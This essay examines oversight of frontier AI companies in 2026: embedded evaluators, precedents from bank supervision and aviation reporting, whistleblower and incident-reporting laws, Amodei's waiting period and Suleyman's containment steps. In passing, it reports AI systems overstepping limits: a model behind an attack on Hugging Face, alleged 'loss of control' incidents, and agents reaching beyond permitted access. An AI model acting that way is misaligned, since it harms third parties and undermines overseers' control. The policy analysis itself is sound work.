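Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

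The rule about conversations could matter most. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, though perhaps not what it was.

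### What happened to bank examiners

Amodei based his proposal partly on banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic makes the same comparison but admits it isn't perfect. The history of bank supervision is a fair test of the idea because examiners had offices, documents and legal powers. They still missed or tolerated some very large problems.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and a workplace where people hesitated to disagree with colleagues. The New York Fed then hired specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her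 superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in 2012 when she wouldn't. The New York Fed denied this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in some of them examiners sounded reluctant to press Goldman even when they had doubts.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. Better evidence comes from American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting, on a fixed schedule and with the same rating scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which is a worrying precedent for California, where many frontier developers are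 based.

Supervision still appears to do some good. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from examiners because of how they ranked in size within their district. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans but grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed supervisors for acting too slowly. AI evaluators have even less power, since they can publish a finding but can't order a company to act on it. Apollo acknowledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

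Bank examiners' findings are usually secret, but METR can publish its own. That should make it harder for a friendly evaluator to overlook something in private, at least if other experts read the reports. The small number of evaluators is a bigger problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. Rotation helps stop examiners from growing too close to the people they inspect.

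Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how this kind of arrangement can distort results. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way, although few organisations can do the work, which would limit how random the choice could be.

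### Protecting people who report

An evaluator who doesn't know where to look may depend on an employee to point out a danger. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, protects some employees who report one. As passed, it forbids frontier developers to punish these employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns, tell the employee each month what they have done about the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

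That monthly update is a sensible answer to the deaf effect, because it keeps a manager from dropping the matter. But the law's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have qualified. His complaint was also about the whole industry's race, which isn't a violation of SB 53, and he made it publicly on X.

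The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors whatever their role, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. People who lost their jobs for making such reports could seek reinstatement and back pay, and a company couldn't use an employment contract to make them give up these rights. Neither law would protect someone who simply thinks that AI is advancing too fast.

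Aviation handles warnings differently. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain about six weeks earlier for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA runs it because NASA can't punish pilots. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if there was no crime or crash.

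SB 53 protects people from their employer when they report problems, and the aviation system also protects them from the regulator. A similar system for AI could collect reports of small failures, such as an agent trying to access something it wasn't supposed to, from engineers who would never call themselves whistleblowers. The aviation system would be hard to copy exactly, because removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report might still identify the company. Confidential reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

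California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit shows that an official will act on information about incidents, but it also gives companies a reason to consult their lawyers before reporting any. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law might not have helped Australia with the Medicare breach, because most of its definitions of such an incident require somebody to have been hurt, and nobody was.

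### Rules that bind every company

California's law was the first of several. By December 2026, governments and companies had produced a mixture of laws, promises and proposals.

| Measure | Main contents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted |
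| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports | In force; the European Commission can enforce it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls and independent assessment | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| California governor's recommendations | Emergency shutdown, independent evaluators, a cap on computing power for AI that does AI research | Awaiting a legislature that returns on 7 December |
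| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, power to halt | Published on 30 November; not a bill |

The three state laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's legislature originally wanted to ban companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban. How officials carry out the laws will matter too. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices about SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

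The European Union has stronger powers. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for each violation. But the European rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI hadn't released the model mostly responsible for attacking Hugging Face.

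The White House Accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. But no court can enforce those commitments. Although Amodei welcomed the Accord, he thinks only a law will secure general compliance, because one company breaking a promise is enough to put the public at risk.

Amodei had called for legislation before. In June 2026, when Anthropic published a proposal for testing frontier models, he worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. His November principles would cover models that a company trains or uses internally. Government agencies or licensed private auditors would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. According to Portfolio, the principles would let the government halt the training or use of a model that passed certain capability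 thresholds without adequate safeguards, even if nobody had identified an immediate threat.

The waiting period is the most unusual part. Amodei wants to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast the work becomes. If building a model takes 120 days, the wait would reduce the number of generations from about three a year to fewer than two. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the wait would reduce the number from about twelve a year to three.

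| Days to build each model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

The limit's effect therefore grows from small to large as AI takes over most of the research from people. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. A wait of that length would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Real companies could also keep working with older models during the wait or make each generation a larger step. They could also describe a new model as a minor update, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as new.

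Some critics think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Portfolio's summary of reporting by Axios emphasised that there were still no new laws or real enforcement. The Business Times wrote that safety legislation had become more likely after the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections. California may move first. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Congress would have to overcome a presidential veto, whereas the state's governor and legislature broadly agree. He expects any serious threat to California's rules to come from the courts. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can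 exceed.

### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman had proposed a broader programme in *The Coming Wave*. Its ten steps are meant to achieve containment, his term for limiting the harmful and unforeseen effects of new technologies.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An Apollo-style programme of safety research | Governments and developers | Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff, but nothing approaches Apollo's scale |
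| Audits of what models can do | Developers and auditors | Evaluators are at work, mostly by invitation |
| Buying time through control of hardware | Governments | Congress is negotiating three export bills |
| Critics who help to build AI | Critics and developers | Critics inspect models more than they build them |
| Motives other than profit | Owners and executives | Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, sold shares to the public in November |
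| Governments that understand AI | Governments | Suleyman still sees no regulator with enough technical skill |
| International treaties | Governments | None on frontier AI, but the United States and China have an incident hotline |
| A self-critical culture | Executives and staff | Companies have admitted serious failures, sometimes months late |
| A mass public movement | The public | Polls show concern, and some lawmakers are responding |
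| A stable outcome that doesn't rely too much on delay | Everyone | Too vague to judge |

The list was still fairly relevant in 2026, when audits, hardware controls and public pressure were all part of the debate. These measures can work even on an executive who thinks the warnings are nonsense. For example, a company can't train a model on chips its government won't let it buy.

The step about culture is much weaker. Suleyman wants AI companies to admit openly when the status quo isn't working, but the people who would have to create this culture are the powerful people he had spent years watching appear to agree with criticism and then do nothing. They decide whom to promote, which failures to discuss and whether an engineer with bad news gets another meeting.

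His own model for this culture is aviation, where people learn from failures and share what they learn. Pilots and mechanics developed these habits with help from a reporting system that kept their names secret and protected them from punishment for honest mistakes. Independent investigators examined crashes whether or not an airline wanted to learn from them. These rules probably helped create the culture. A frontier developer could also start with rules, by setting a deadline for passing on bad news and protecting whoever passes it on, instead of asking its executives to become more humble.

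Suleyman now relies less on goodwill. He told Axios that there was no way forward without regulation, and that the large auditing organisations already working in finance and aviation should do more to check AI. Herrera reported that Microsoft has also published a code of conduct with a chain of command and constraints, but Microsoft can rewrite it as easily as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### The case against binding rules

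Rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. Trump's adviser David Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated a draft bill that would apply to models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's leading ones. He says a start-up that adapted a large, freely available model could face audits, embedded inspectors and a court-ordered halt. Amodei says the rules he supports would apply only or mainly to frontier developers.

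The argument depends on which companies the bill covers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. SB 53 therefore reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but a small company with a very dangerous model would escape those duties.

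A regulator with the power to halt development will also halt some safe models. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator will halt 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about six halts in seven will be mistakes. The policy is still worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous model is more than about seven times the cost of a halt. But after six expensive mistakes, officials will find it hard to defend a seventh halt, even if it is justified.

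Tests of AI capability may not yet be good enough to support binding rules. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out that Amodei concedes the necessary measures of capability are still in development. Desai says nobody can enforce a threshold until they exist. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits but are still learning about the pitfalls.

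Like executives, officials can misjudge growth, avoid bad news and stay quiet in front of their superiors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would hold the power to stop it. The bank examiners show that his concern is reasonable. Officials might also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a medicine that nobody discovered.

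A halt works only if an official is convinced that it is necessary, so it moves the problem of persuasion from the company to the government. A waiting period starts automatically, and officials decide only whether to extend it. This makes it more dependable when the people in charge are unconvinced, but it also delays harmless models. Court review and a requirement to publish reasons could restrain an agency that extended every wait.

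National rules do not bind competitors in other countries. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that a slowdown depends on rivals at home and abroad agreeing to matching limits, and that no treaty requires them to. Amodei's plan to restrict China's access to chips could provide more time while the American lead lasts, but it also gives China a reason to distrust any limits the United States proposes.

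Suleyman thinks that an agreement with China is the only way forward, because a system that nobody can control is as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rivals. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the single principle that people must keep control of AI, and Demis Hassabis supports him. Countries should find it easy to sign up to such a broad principle, but it would be harder for them to agree on who may inspect a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, and what happens if the inspectors find a problem.
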